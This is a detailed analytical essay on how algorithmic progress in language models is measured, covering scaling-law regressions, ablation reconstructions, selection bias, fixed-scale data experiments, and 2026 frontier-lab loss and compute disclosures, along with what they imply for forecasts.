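The eight-month figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Instead of training old and new models side by side, they collected published results for 231 language models on two standard sets of test text, WikiText and Penn Treebank. They then fitted the Chinchilla formula with an extra factor for the passage of time:

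L = E + A/(N·e^(n·t))^α + B/(D·e^(d·t))^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and t the number of years since a reference date. The rates n and d measure how quickly developers got better at using parameters and data. Training compute is about 6ND, so these improvements multiply effective compute by e^(n + d) each year, on top of the growth in actual compute. On their own, they double effective compute every ln 2/(n + d) years.

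Neither n nor d depends on the size of the model or its dataset, so the formula gives a 2023 method the same multiplier in a run of 10^16 FLOP as in one of 10^24. The exponents α and β are also the same for LSTMs and Transformers, and for every year. The fit must therefore attribute the effect of any technique that steepens the loss curve to another term, most naturally the time trend.

For example, suppose developers had switched to the Transformer in 2018 and had then only built larger ones. As compute grew, the loss above its floor would fall with an exponent of 0.093. A regression that fits a single exponent to Transformers and older networks might estimate 0.080 instead. If compute grew 4.1-fold a year, the time trend would absorb the difference, and the fit would show algorithms improving by about 26% a year even though they had not changed. The 0.080 is invented, but *The nature of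 LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the same mechanism when it calls the eight-month figure mostly an artifact.

Ho and colleagues were aware of the problem. They compared about 90 versions of the formula, and the few that let the exponents change over time fitted the data nearly as well as the one they chose. Their data therefore can't distinguish a steady gain at every scale from a change in slope. They would have needed more results from old methods trained with a lot of compute and new methods trained with little, but developers seldom published either.

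The estimate is also imprecise. The preprint gives a doubling time of 8.4 months for the preferred formula, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, that interval allows a total gain of anywhere from 190-fold to 17 million-fold. In the final conference version, Ho and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 6.1 months for the preferred formula and 7.5 months across all the formulas they considered.

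The often-quoted 22,000-fold gain from better algorithms comes from extending a trend over 2014 to 2023, and the researchers warn that they never directly observed a gain of even 10,000-fold. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Even if the 22,000-fold figure is right, more than half of the growth in effective compute, measured logarithmically, came from using more compute.

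They also estimated how much of the progress came from the Transformer. They assumed that it lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale, and estimated the reduction at 4.6%. This is equivalent to 7.2 times as much compute in runs of 10^25 FLOP and 6.6 times as much in runs of 10^22. The gain hardly varies with scale because of the fixed-percentage assumption. By this estimate, the Transformer accounts for about a fifth of all progress, compared with almost three-quarters in the MIT reconstruction, where its gain grows with scale.

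### Rebuilding the total from its parts

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain one technique at a time. They started with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a model with an older version and measure how much worse the model performs. They measured how much compute each variant of a small Transformer (3.6 million parameters) needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the variants could reach.

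| Newer component | Older component | Gain on its own |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| Normalization before each block | Normalization after each block | 1.87 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | Less than 1.05 |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |

Multiplying such gains overstates what the components achieve together. Multiplication predicts a 21.7-fold saving from the full set of changes between the LSTM and the modern Transformer, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car would probably run worse than the original Model T because its other parts weren't designed for that engine, so the test would exaggerate how much of a century's progress was due to engines.

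The mismatch is less clear for the components added after 2017. Their separate gains multiply to 3.55, while their combined gain is 1.33 when estimated from the fitted scaling laws and 2.7 when estimated from individual training curves. Neither estimate is firm, because how the researchers read their own curves changes the result by a factor of two. Both are still below 3.55 and far below 22,000.

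Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from earlier studies for improvements that were too hard to test in such small models: a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts, at most 3 for better data, and 1.68 for better tokenizers, which split text into tokens. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 80. This is probably too high, since the team had just found that multiplying individual gains overstates their combined effect. Small-scale experiments therefore leave a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

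The scaling experiments account for most of the missing gain. When their results are extrapolated to the compute frontier of 2023, switching from the LSTM to the Transformer gives a 352-fold gain, and the better split between model size and data gives a 3.7-fold gain. Techniques whose gain is the same at every scale contribute another factor of about 2.6, mostly from the twofold gain assumed for mixtures of experts. Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

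The 22,000 from the regression is 6.5 times the rebuilt total of 3,360. Better data and tokenizers, which the team left out of the rebuilt total because the estimates were so uncertain, could account for a factor of about 5. But the match is this close partly by luck. Gundlach and colleagues describe the 22,000 as covering 2012 to 2023, but it covers only the nine years from 2014. Halving every eight months for eleven years would give about 93,000, which is 28 times the rebuilt total. With the halving time of 6.1 months from the final version of the regression, even nine years would give more than 200,000.

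The rebuilt total is just as uncertain, since modest changes in the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents move it from about 500 to about 36,000. With this much uncertainty, the two numbers could agree even if one were wrong. The reconstruction does show that a few known techniques can produce a total in the thousands if their gains grow with compute as the small experiments suggest. In that case, the historical trend can be explained without assuming a long list of undiscovered improvements.

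Gundlach and colleagues cite Ho's group for a 60-fold gain from the Transformer to support their own estimate of a 77-fold gain at 2017 compute, but this comparison appears to be mistaken. Ho's group estimated a 7.2-fold gain in the preprint and a 9.6-fold gain in the final version. The closest figure to 60 that Ho's group reports is a 61-fold gain over a 2014 translation network, quoted from Hernandez and Brown.

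### Doubling times with fixed and growing compute

If efficiency grows by a factor of G over M months, it doubles every M/log₂(G) months. People have applied this conversion to different periods and to different versions of the MIT paper, so the table separates the original version from the later revision.

| Source | Period | Size of the training runs | Total gain | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
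| Ho and colleagues | 2014–2023 | Assumed not to matter | 22,000 | 7.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, original | 2012–2023 | Growing with the frontier | 6,930 | 10.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, revised | 2012–2023 | Growing with the frontier | 3,360 | 11.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, revised, with data and tokenizers | 2012–2023 | Fixed at about 10^16 FLOP | About 80 | 21 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, original | 2017–2025 | Growing with the frontier | 21,400 | 6.7 |
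| Gundlach and colleagues, original | 2017–2025 | Fixed at 10^18 FLOP | 155 | 13 |

Forethought uses the last two rows to argue that holding compute fixed roughly halves the rate of progress. Both totals come from the original version, and the second is doubtful. The text of that version gives only a 20-fold gain over a decade at 10^18 FLOP, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would predict. The revised experiments suggest an intermediate figure. Near 10^18 FLOP, the Transformer's gain is about 29, and doubling it to account for mixtures of experts gives about 60. Over eight years, a gain of 60 means a doubling time of 16 months, compared with 22 months for a gain of 20.

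The starting date affects the estimated doubling time as much as the choice of version does. The reconstruction includes no improvements to language models between 2012 and 2017, because its LSTM is a generic design that was already available in 2012. The entire 3,360-fold gain therefore comes from 2017 onward. Spread over the eleven years from 2012, that gain gives a doubling time of 11.3 months, but over the six years from 2017 it gives 6.1 months.

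Progress was also less even than a single doubling time suggests. At fixed compute, nearly all of it came at once, when developers adopted the Transformer. The techniques with constant gains added a factor of 2.6 over the following six years, or one doubling every 52 months. Forethought likewise notes that the doubling time for the 155-fold total becomes far longer without the Transformer. Someone who had trained only small Transformers since 2018 would have seen much slower improvement than the headline rate, at least from changes to the model itself.

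### Progress measured against different reference algorithms

Scale dependence causes another problem for any historical rate, which Gundlach and colleagues illustrate with an imaginary series of models. All the models share one design, a modern Transformer with a mixture of experts, but each year's model uses more compute than the last, in line with the historical trend.

These models become about 63% more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, even though nobody has invented anything new, because the LSTM falls further behind as training runs grow. If this year's model has a gain of 100, next year's will have 163 and the one after that 266. Relative to dense Transformers, all three models have a gain of 2, which shows no progress from year to year.

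The 63% comes from the original version of the paper. With the revised exponents and compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the formula for the gain gives about 48%. The figure of zero assumes that mixtures of experts give the same twofold gain at every scale. The Ant Group formula would give about 15% a year instead.

If the reference method lies between these two, the measured rate of progress changes over time. Suppose the old method is a dense Transformer whose developers use the Kaplan rule to divide compute between model size and training data. Using the published Chinchilla constants, the gain from a better split rises from a factor of 1.2 to 1.8 between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, and from 3.4 to 7.3 between 10^22 and 10^23. At the historical growth rate of compute, the new method would appear to improve by about 28% a year in the first range and 60% in the second, even though its design never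 changed. A forecaster might mistake this for research speeding up.

Each of these rates is correct for a different question. A historian estimating how much compute developers would need today if they had kept their 2012 methods should use the LSTM as the reference. A forecaster who wants to know how fast current methods are improving should use current methods as the reference. The LSTM-based rate provides almost no information about that, because it can stay at 63% for years after developers stop finding useful ideas.

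### Bias from developers' choices

Even if every technique had the same gain at all scales, a regression over published models could get the rate of progress wrong. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. Ho's formula gives every developer in a given year the same efficiency, so the regression doesn't account for some developers being more efficient than others.

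Whitfill simplifies the problem by considering only the amount of data, D:

ln L = constant − β·ln D − b·t − β·ε

Here t is time, b is the effect of each year's improvement, and ε is how much better a developer's methods are than the average for that year. The rate of progress is b/β, because a year of better algorithms lowers the loss as much as increasing ln D by b/β would. The regression leaves out ε. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the regression attributes some of the effect of their methods to data, so it overestimates β and underestimates the rate of progress. If better methods let developers use less data, it underestimates β and overestimates the rate of progress.

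A company with excellent engineers may collect more data and also use it better, but a company that is already ahead has less reason to pay for more data. We don't know which effect is stronger. Whitfill ran simulations based on the dataset sizes and dates in Ho's collection, with true progress set at 45% a year. Estimated progress was 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and hidden skill was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns that the exact numbers depend on how much he assumed developers differ.

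Whitfill roughly estimates the actual error. Controlled experiments, in which the methods stay the same, give a β of about 0.37, while Ho's group estimated about 0.04. If b is right, progress is overstated by a factor of about nine. This correction applies to the yearly rate, not the total, so it reduces a 22,000-fold gain to a 3-fold gain.

Much of that difference has a simpler explanation. The experimental value describes how the loss above its irreducible floor falls, but Ho and colleagues left the floor out of nearly all their formulas and fitted the whole loss. The whole loss falls by a smaller percentage because part of it never changes. With the corrected Chinchilla constants and a very large model, an exponent of 0.37 for the part above the floor corresponds to an exponent for the whole loss of about 0.10 when the data grows from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens, and 0.05 from 10 billion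 to 100 billion. Leaving out the floor shrinks the measured effect of time in about the same proportion, so b/β hardly changes. Ho and colleagues also found that adding a floor made little practical difference to their doubling times.

The ninefold correction is therefore weak, and Whitfill calls it a first pass. His general argument is sound and applies to nearly every estimate based on published models. He suggests running experiments that assign methods and compute independently, or finding an outside event that changed developers' access to compute without changing their methods.

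### Benchmark scores and changes in slope

Benchmark scores can reflect improvements that pretraining loss misses. For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho, a lead author of the regression study, and four other researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model m gets a capability number C_m and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b, and the predicted score is

score = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b))

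where σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models can share a scale even if they never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests together.

The fit uses no information about dates or training compute, which makes it a better starting point than a formula with a built-in time trend. The best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. To estimate algorithmic progress from these scores, however, the researchers had to add data on training compute and assume that better methods shift the line of capability against compute without changing its slope. Their estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

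This agreement is only weak evidence about scale dependence. Suppose two methods are equally capable at 10^20 FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 point of capability with the older method and 1.25 with the newer one. At 10^22 FLOP the newer method leads by half a point, which the older one could match with 3.2 times as much compute. At 10^26 it leads by 1.5 points, and the older method would need 32 times as much. If every available model had used around 10^26 FLOP, a 32-fold shift would fit the scores closely, but the estimate would be ten times too high for anyone training at 10^22.

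### Better data at a fixed scale

Patel and Han ran the kind of experiment Whitfill recommends, though at a small scale. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public dataset and an openly published recipe for building and training a model. The first recipe was GPT-2's and the last was that of OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained models on various combinations of recipe and dataset, with up to 10^19 FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because loss on a fixed text would have favored whichever dataset resembled that text.

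At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since adding a separate effect for each recipe and each dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. The effects separated more cleanly than in the MIT ablations, perhaps because each recipe was a complete package whose parts its developers had already fitted together.

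If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, doubling every 13 months. Model changes alone doubled it every 38 months and data alone every 20. All of this progress came after the adoption of the Transformer, in runs of fixed size. The combined rate is much faster than the 52-month doubling time implied by the constant-gain techniques in the MIT reconstruction, mainly because the reconstruction leaves out data.

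The results are therefore a serious objection to the idea that almost all progress depended on growing compute, but they don't establish how much of the 12-fold gain applies to a frontier run. The GPT-2-era dataset contained only about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Recent datasets draw on the whole web and use filters trained to predict which text improves a model's performance. Those filters may favor text that resembles benchmark questions, and the gain from filtering should shrink in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues note that in the study behind the DCLM dataset, which covered runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, most common web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, although DCLM's developers claimed a tenfold gain for their own dataset.

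For large runs, the 12.0 is therefore probably too high, while the 3.7 is probably too low because it includes little of the gain from model changes that matter mainly at scale. A forecaster can't multiply the two and apply the result to frontier models.

### What the headline rates combine

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes considers three estimates of algorithmic progress that seem to support one another. Ho's regression gives a halving time of eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guesses that algorithmic progress is now about fourfold a year, which implies a halving time of about six months. In a different study, Gundlach and colleagues estimate about threefold a year, or a halving time of about seven and a half months. Byrnes argues that the similarity of these rates is a coincidence.

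The threefold estimate concerns the price of using a finished model, not the compute needed to train one. Byrnes attributes most of the change to distillation, in which small models are trained to imitate large ones. As the largest models improve, their imitators improve too, so ever smaller models can reach a given quality. This can continue even if training the large models becomes no more efficient.

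Amodei's figure seems to include engineering that makes better use of the chips, which can lead to double counting. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their peak speed. It buys many more, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the rate drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring the rate back to 60%. This makes training 1.5 times faster, and the company may reasonably call it algorithmic progress. But a forecaster who multiplies the growth in chips by 1.5 gets too large a total, because each chip is running no faster than it did before the purchase. Such gains are also limited, since no chip can exceed its peak speed.

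Byrnes estimates that the learning method itself (the network, optimizer and training settings) has had an efficiency gain of less than 10x since 2018 beyond the Transformer, or about 30% a year. He treats three other kinds of progress separately: methods that make long contexts practical, better data, and training that gives a model new abilities instead of making old ones cheaper. He doesn't estimate the gain from long contexts, and he doubts that efficiency is the right measure for reinforcement learning.

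Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from using the hardware more efficiently, 5 from better learning methods and 8 from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations that training requires. Together they reduce it 40-fold over seven years, which means that efficiency doubled every 16 months.

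Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and he chose the four factors to give the right total. But seven months later, Patel and Han published an experiment that gave a similar division for nearly the same years, with 3.7 for models and 12.0 for data. In both, fixed-scale progress is roughly half as fast as the eight-month headline rate, and data contributes more than model design.

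## What frontier laboratories' own loss and compute figures show

Few public comparisons of old and new training methods go beyond 10^23 FLOP, about 1/200 of the compute used to train GPT-4. Only the companies that train frontier models know how loss behaves with far more compute, and two of them published some of their figures in November and December 2026. OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026 than in the three years before, and Anthropic trained some frontier models with surprisingly little compute. But neither company gave both the loss and the compute for the same models, so outsiders still can't tell how much of the improvement depended on scale.

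### OpenAI's loss series

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed pretraining loss as a measure that developers could share, and published it for OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5. The test text is a fixed sample of the company's own code, which is not in the models' training data. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a conversation among OpenAI staff, they like this test because the code has never been public, so a model can't do well by memorizing it.

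GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI has since reached a loss below 0.8, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 is equivalent to choosing the next token from 2.1 equally likely options instead of 2.7. Code is much more predictable than ordinary web text.

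Cotra and Denain of METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, plotted the 13 published losses by release date and fitted two straight lines, leaving out one unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.90 to 0.76 would take more than six years at the earlier rate and about eleven months at the later one.

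The flat stretch before 2026 partly reflects which models OpenAI chose to release. GPT-4o, o1 and o3, for example, count as three separate points despite their nearly equal losses. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 in February 2025, a year before the break, but OpenAI then went back to weaker pretrained models, presumably because they were cheaper to run. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that even GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's. A line through the lowest loss achieved by each date would bend less sharply.

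The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the series may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer put 5% more code into each token, equally good predictions would give a 5% higher loss per token, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would correspond to 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. OpenAI would then have made more progress before 2026 than the published losses suggest. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact, and OpenAI concedes that the test sample is small.

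Ord also objected that newer models train on more code, so a test on code would overstate their improvement. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov checked this on the pretrained versions of 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured their loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous mixture, correcting for differences between tokenizers. The three losses correlated strongly, and using one instead of another hardly changed his results. This weakens the objection, although OpenAI could have shifted toward code more abruptly than the developers of open models did.

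### What could have caused the break

A company can lower its loss by using more compute or by using it better. In the simplest case,

L = E + a·(G·C)^(−α)

where C is training compute and G is algorithmic efficiency. Only their product matters, so a tenfold larger run and a tenfold more efficient method give exactly the same loss. A series of losses can therefore reveal at most the growth in effective compute, G·C, and even that requires knowing the irreducible loss E and the exponent α. Neither is public for OpenAI's code. The table shows how much effective compute would have to grow to lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.76, using three invented values of E and two exponents from published studies of text.

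| Irreducible loss E | Growth needed if α = 0.093 | Growth needed if α = 0.154 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| 0.4 | 34-fold | 8-fold |
| 0.6 | 860-fold | 59-fold |

A fourfold increase could come from one larger run with no new ideas, while an 860-fold increase almost certainly couldn't.

GPT-4.5 provides a rough check on the compute explanation. In the conversation covered by *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff described each whole version number as a hundredfold increase in compute, so a half step should be about tenfold. The loss fell by 0.034 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, then by another 0.116 to reach 0.76. If compute alone explained this second drop, which is 3.4 times as large as the first, it would have required about 2,600 times as much compute in under two years. At the historical growth rate of 4.1-fold a year, compute would have grown about elevenfold, enough for roughly a third of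 the second drop.

So more compute alone probably doesn't explain the break, but that estimate is weak. The tenfold step may refer to effective compute, the change of tokenizer may hide part of GPT-4.5's improvement, and its training run may have used compute inefficiently. If it did, fixing the problem would lower the loss quickly without the 2,600-fold increase.

Better algorithms could have made up the difference, and AI systems may have helped researchers find them. The timing counts against AI help as the cause of the initial break in February, because the models released around then were based on work from 2025, when AI assistants were weaker. AI help is a more plausible reason for loss to have kept falling so fast later in the year. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) cites an OpenAI graph in which daily spending on AI tokens by the heavier users among the company's researchers roughly doubled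 between July 10 and August 15, 2026, to $7,500.

The trend in capability is another reason to doubt that research accelerated generally. METR researchers noted on December 5 that OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two capability indices did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A general acceleration should have sped up training after pretraining as well, making the indices rise faster. The researchers' hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which might explain the mismatch.

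### Two years of research in one model

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a reply to METR, gives the most specific explanation. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated meanwhile, and then used computing capacity that had grown while its pretraining runs had not. About five or six months separated Spud from the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra. By outside estimates, a very large run takes three or four months, so there was time for at least one further scale-up.

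gw calls this the null hypothesis and criticizes METR for leaving it out. It fits the date of the break better than the alternatives do, and it requires no sudden increase in the rate of discovery. It is weaker on what came afterwards. A backlog runs out, so the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has caught up. The unreleased model instead has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, and Pachocki thinks a similar avalanche of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. One more model is not enough to decide the matter, particularly if OpenAI is still using up spare compute.

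If the account is right, the gain can't be split cleanly between compute and algorithms. Suppose OpenAI's old recipe has an effective compute of 1 at its old compute budget. With ten times the budget, the recipe becomes unstable and reaches only 2. The new recipe reaches 2 at the old budget and 20 at the larger one.

| | Old budget | Ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 1 | 2 |
| New recipe | 2 | 20 |

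Adding the compute first credits it with a factor of 2 and the recipe with 10, while changing the recipe first reverses those figures. Each change alone gives a factor of 2, and these multiply to only 4. The remaining factor of 5 exists because the new recipe works in large runs and the old one doesn't. The recipe is a scale-dependent technique, like the model improvements that Patel and Han credit with making larger runs possible, and a small test would have measured its gain as 2. Delayed research doesn't have to be scale-dependent. A better mixture of data, for example, might have helped just as much at the old budget.

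### Anthropic's series

Anthropic replied on December 4, when Kaplan published the company's loss curve from Claude 1 in 2023 to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model has a sharply lower loss and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, on Anthropic's capability index. Because Anthropic's loss also fell steeply late in 2026, OpenAI's recovery from its own problems is less likely to fully explain the fall in OpenAI's loss, though the two falls might have different causes.

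The two companies' values still can't be compared directly, because each company tests on its own code, and some code is far more repetitive. The units also matter, since GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 is only 0.33 in bits per byte if a token averages four bytes.

According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), only the slopes are comparable. But changing the unit rescales the slopes, so a comparison should at least use percentages. Those percentages would still depend on each codebase's irreducible loss, because the same improvement in a model is a smaller share of the total loss when more of that total is irreducible. Kaplan also warns that a company can shift its loss through how it sets up training or formats the test. The dates of sudden changes are probably the most useful thing to compare.

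Neither series covers post-training, which gave models with equal pretraining losses very different capabilities. Among the open models Ivanov studied, capability at a fixed pretraining loss rose about half as fast as the capability of the best open models (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). Roughly half of recent progress in open models would therefore not appear in a loss series.

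### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

On the day that Kaplan's article came out, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that some took considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he credited much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms. He still regards compute as an important basis for AI research. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that he later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

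A model just under the limit would have used only about five times as much compute as GPT-4, despite coming more than three years later. Had frontier runs grown 4.1-fold a year since GPT-4's release, they would have reached about 2 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026. Some of the Claude models at the frontier therefore used at most a twentieth of that amount, which makes it hard to maintain that every advance needs a larger training run than the one before.

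A weaker claim could still be true, that progress depends on occasional very large runs. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that McCandlish said "most" models. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and Nesov thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. The smaller models may also have learned from the larger ones. Suppose a company trains one model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and uses its outputs to train ten others with 3 × 10^25 each. Ten of the eleven models would be below 10^26 FLOP, but all ten would depend on the largest one. dprkay sees a possible sign of this at Anthropic, where the Opus models have recently improved by about 35 points a year on the company's index and the Mythos models by 27 to 29. At those rates Opus would overtake Mythos before long, so a natural but partial explanation is that Opus has been catching up through distillation.

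The limit also covers only a model's training, not the research behind it. A company could use several times 10^26 FLOP on experiments to find a recipe that needs only 5 × 10^25. And a run of 10^26 FLOP is small only by 2026 standards. It is ten million times the compute budget of Patel and Han's experiments, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the algorithms McCandlish credits would have helped at 10^19. His statement shows that a run can stay well below the old trend and still produce a frontier model, but it is weak evidence about whether the methods would work equally well in much smaller runs.

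### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

METR had inside access to more of this evidence. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. One Anthropic researcher favors an explanation other than AI, but the published text redacts what it is.

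METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. dprkay notes that this may not rule out a single jump in scale. He had the published scores replotted, and they were fairly consistent with a jump when Anthropic introduced the larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. With a ten-week delay before the faster progress began, the factor was 1.69. The error bars are wide enough to be consistent with either version or with METR's. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment also mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor.

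nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, offers a different reading. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's showed no such change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. The frontier as a whole didn't speed up fourfold, as two successive doublings would imply, because each company doubled only once. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year or more after OpenAI's.

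Reinforcement learning could plausibly give a one-time gain. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* contains an earlier version of this argument: developers can increase reinforcement learning compute very quickly while it is far below pretraining compute, but once it catches up, it can grow only as fast as total compute. The gain would be less than a year of progress. The pattern at OpenAI looks different, since its faster rate persisted after 2024. Even a one-time increase in the rate might benefit a company for years.

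Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports a link between the acceleration and reasoning models, but it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because developers also began letting models use more compute per answer in the same few months. One of its four measures, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Anthropic's history fits less well with a late gain from reinforcement learning. Its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, so large-scale reinforcement learning would have to have arrived well after the technique itself. The November 2026 model's lower loss is separate evidence of better pretraining, which reinforcement learning can't explain. AI help, larger models and a late gain from reinforcement learning may all have contributed, but the unredacted evidence doesn't show how much each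 did.

The assessment does not settle whether algorithmic progress depends on scale, as Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report*, because training compute kept growing throughout the period. If new algorithms worked only because training runs were getting larger, progress would have looked the same until that growth stopped. He counts METR's finding of no foreseeable bottlenecks as some evidence against this possibility.

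### Figures that would separate the explanations

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for a version of OpenAI's graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, larger runs would explain the break. If they lay below it, the methods must have improved. The compute figures would need to separate pretraining from reinforcement learning and include the compute used for any larger model that supplied training data. The start date of each pretraining run would show whether OpenAI's improvements came from a backlog.

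In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how they allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs. The allocation figures could show how much compute goes into experiments, and AI's share of research would help test METR's explanation, but neither would show whether a method's gain changes with scale.

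For that, a company would have to train both an old recipe and a new one at several compute budgets. Tuned runs of each at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP would take about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in total, or 2% of a 10^26 run, not counting the compute used for tuning. Frontier companies probably have much of this data already, since they use small runs to predict the loss of large ones, but it is also the data that would help their competitors most.

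## Forecasts and compute limits when training runs grow more slowly

A simple forecast of AI progress multiplies growth in training compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. A forecaster who expects a shortage of chips or electricity lowers the growth rate for compute but leaves the one for efficiency unchanged. This is correct only if algorithms would improve just as fast with smaller training runs. The same assumption matters for laws that set limits based on training compute, because the rate of algorithmic progress at a fixed scale determines how soon those limits go out of date.

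### Five years with and without growth in compute

A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. Suppose efficiency grows threefold a year, with a factor of 2 from new methods that work equally well at any scale and a factor of 1.5 from older methods whose gains rise as compute quadruples each year. This split is plausible because the MIT exponents for the Transformer and the LSTM imply a rise of about 1.5-fold when compute quadruples, and Patel and Han's fixed-scale experiments imply about 1.9-fold progress a year.

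| Yearly growth in training compute | Growth in effective compute over five years, if efficiency is independent of compute | The same, if efficiency partly depends on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 249,000 | 249,000 |
| Twofold | 7,800 | 2,800 |
| None | 243 | 32 |

The two forecasts agree exactly while compute keeps growing at its old rate, so a long record of steady growth is no evidence for one over the other. If compute stops growing, the forecast that assumes independence will overestimate five years of improvement by a factor of 7.6. A 243-fold improvement would take almost eight years instead of five, because the true rate would be twofold a year.

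The error is smaller if the forecaster starts from a rate that compares each year's methods with those of the year before. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure progress this way. In his made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the company reports a gain of about 3. If the company had used only 10^25 FLOP for the 2026 model, the 2025 methods might have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, a gain of 2.5.

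The difference is small because this comparison includes only one year of growth in compute. Techniques the company had adopted by 2025 are already part of the older scaling curve, so their growing gains are attributed to compute. The bias still compounds over time. Over five years of flat compute, a 2.5-fold yearly gain produces a 98-fold improvement, while a 3-fold yearly gain produces a 243-fold improvement.

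### Larger training runs and more experiments

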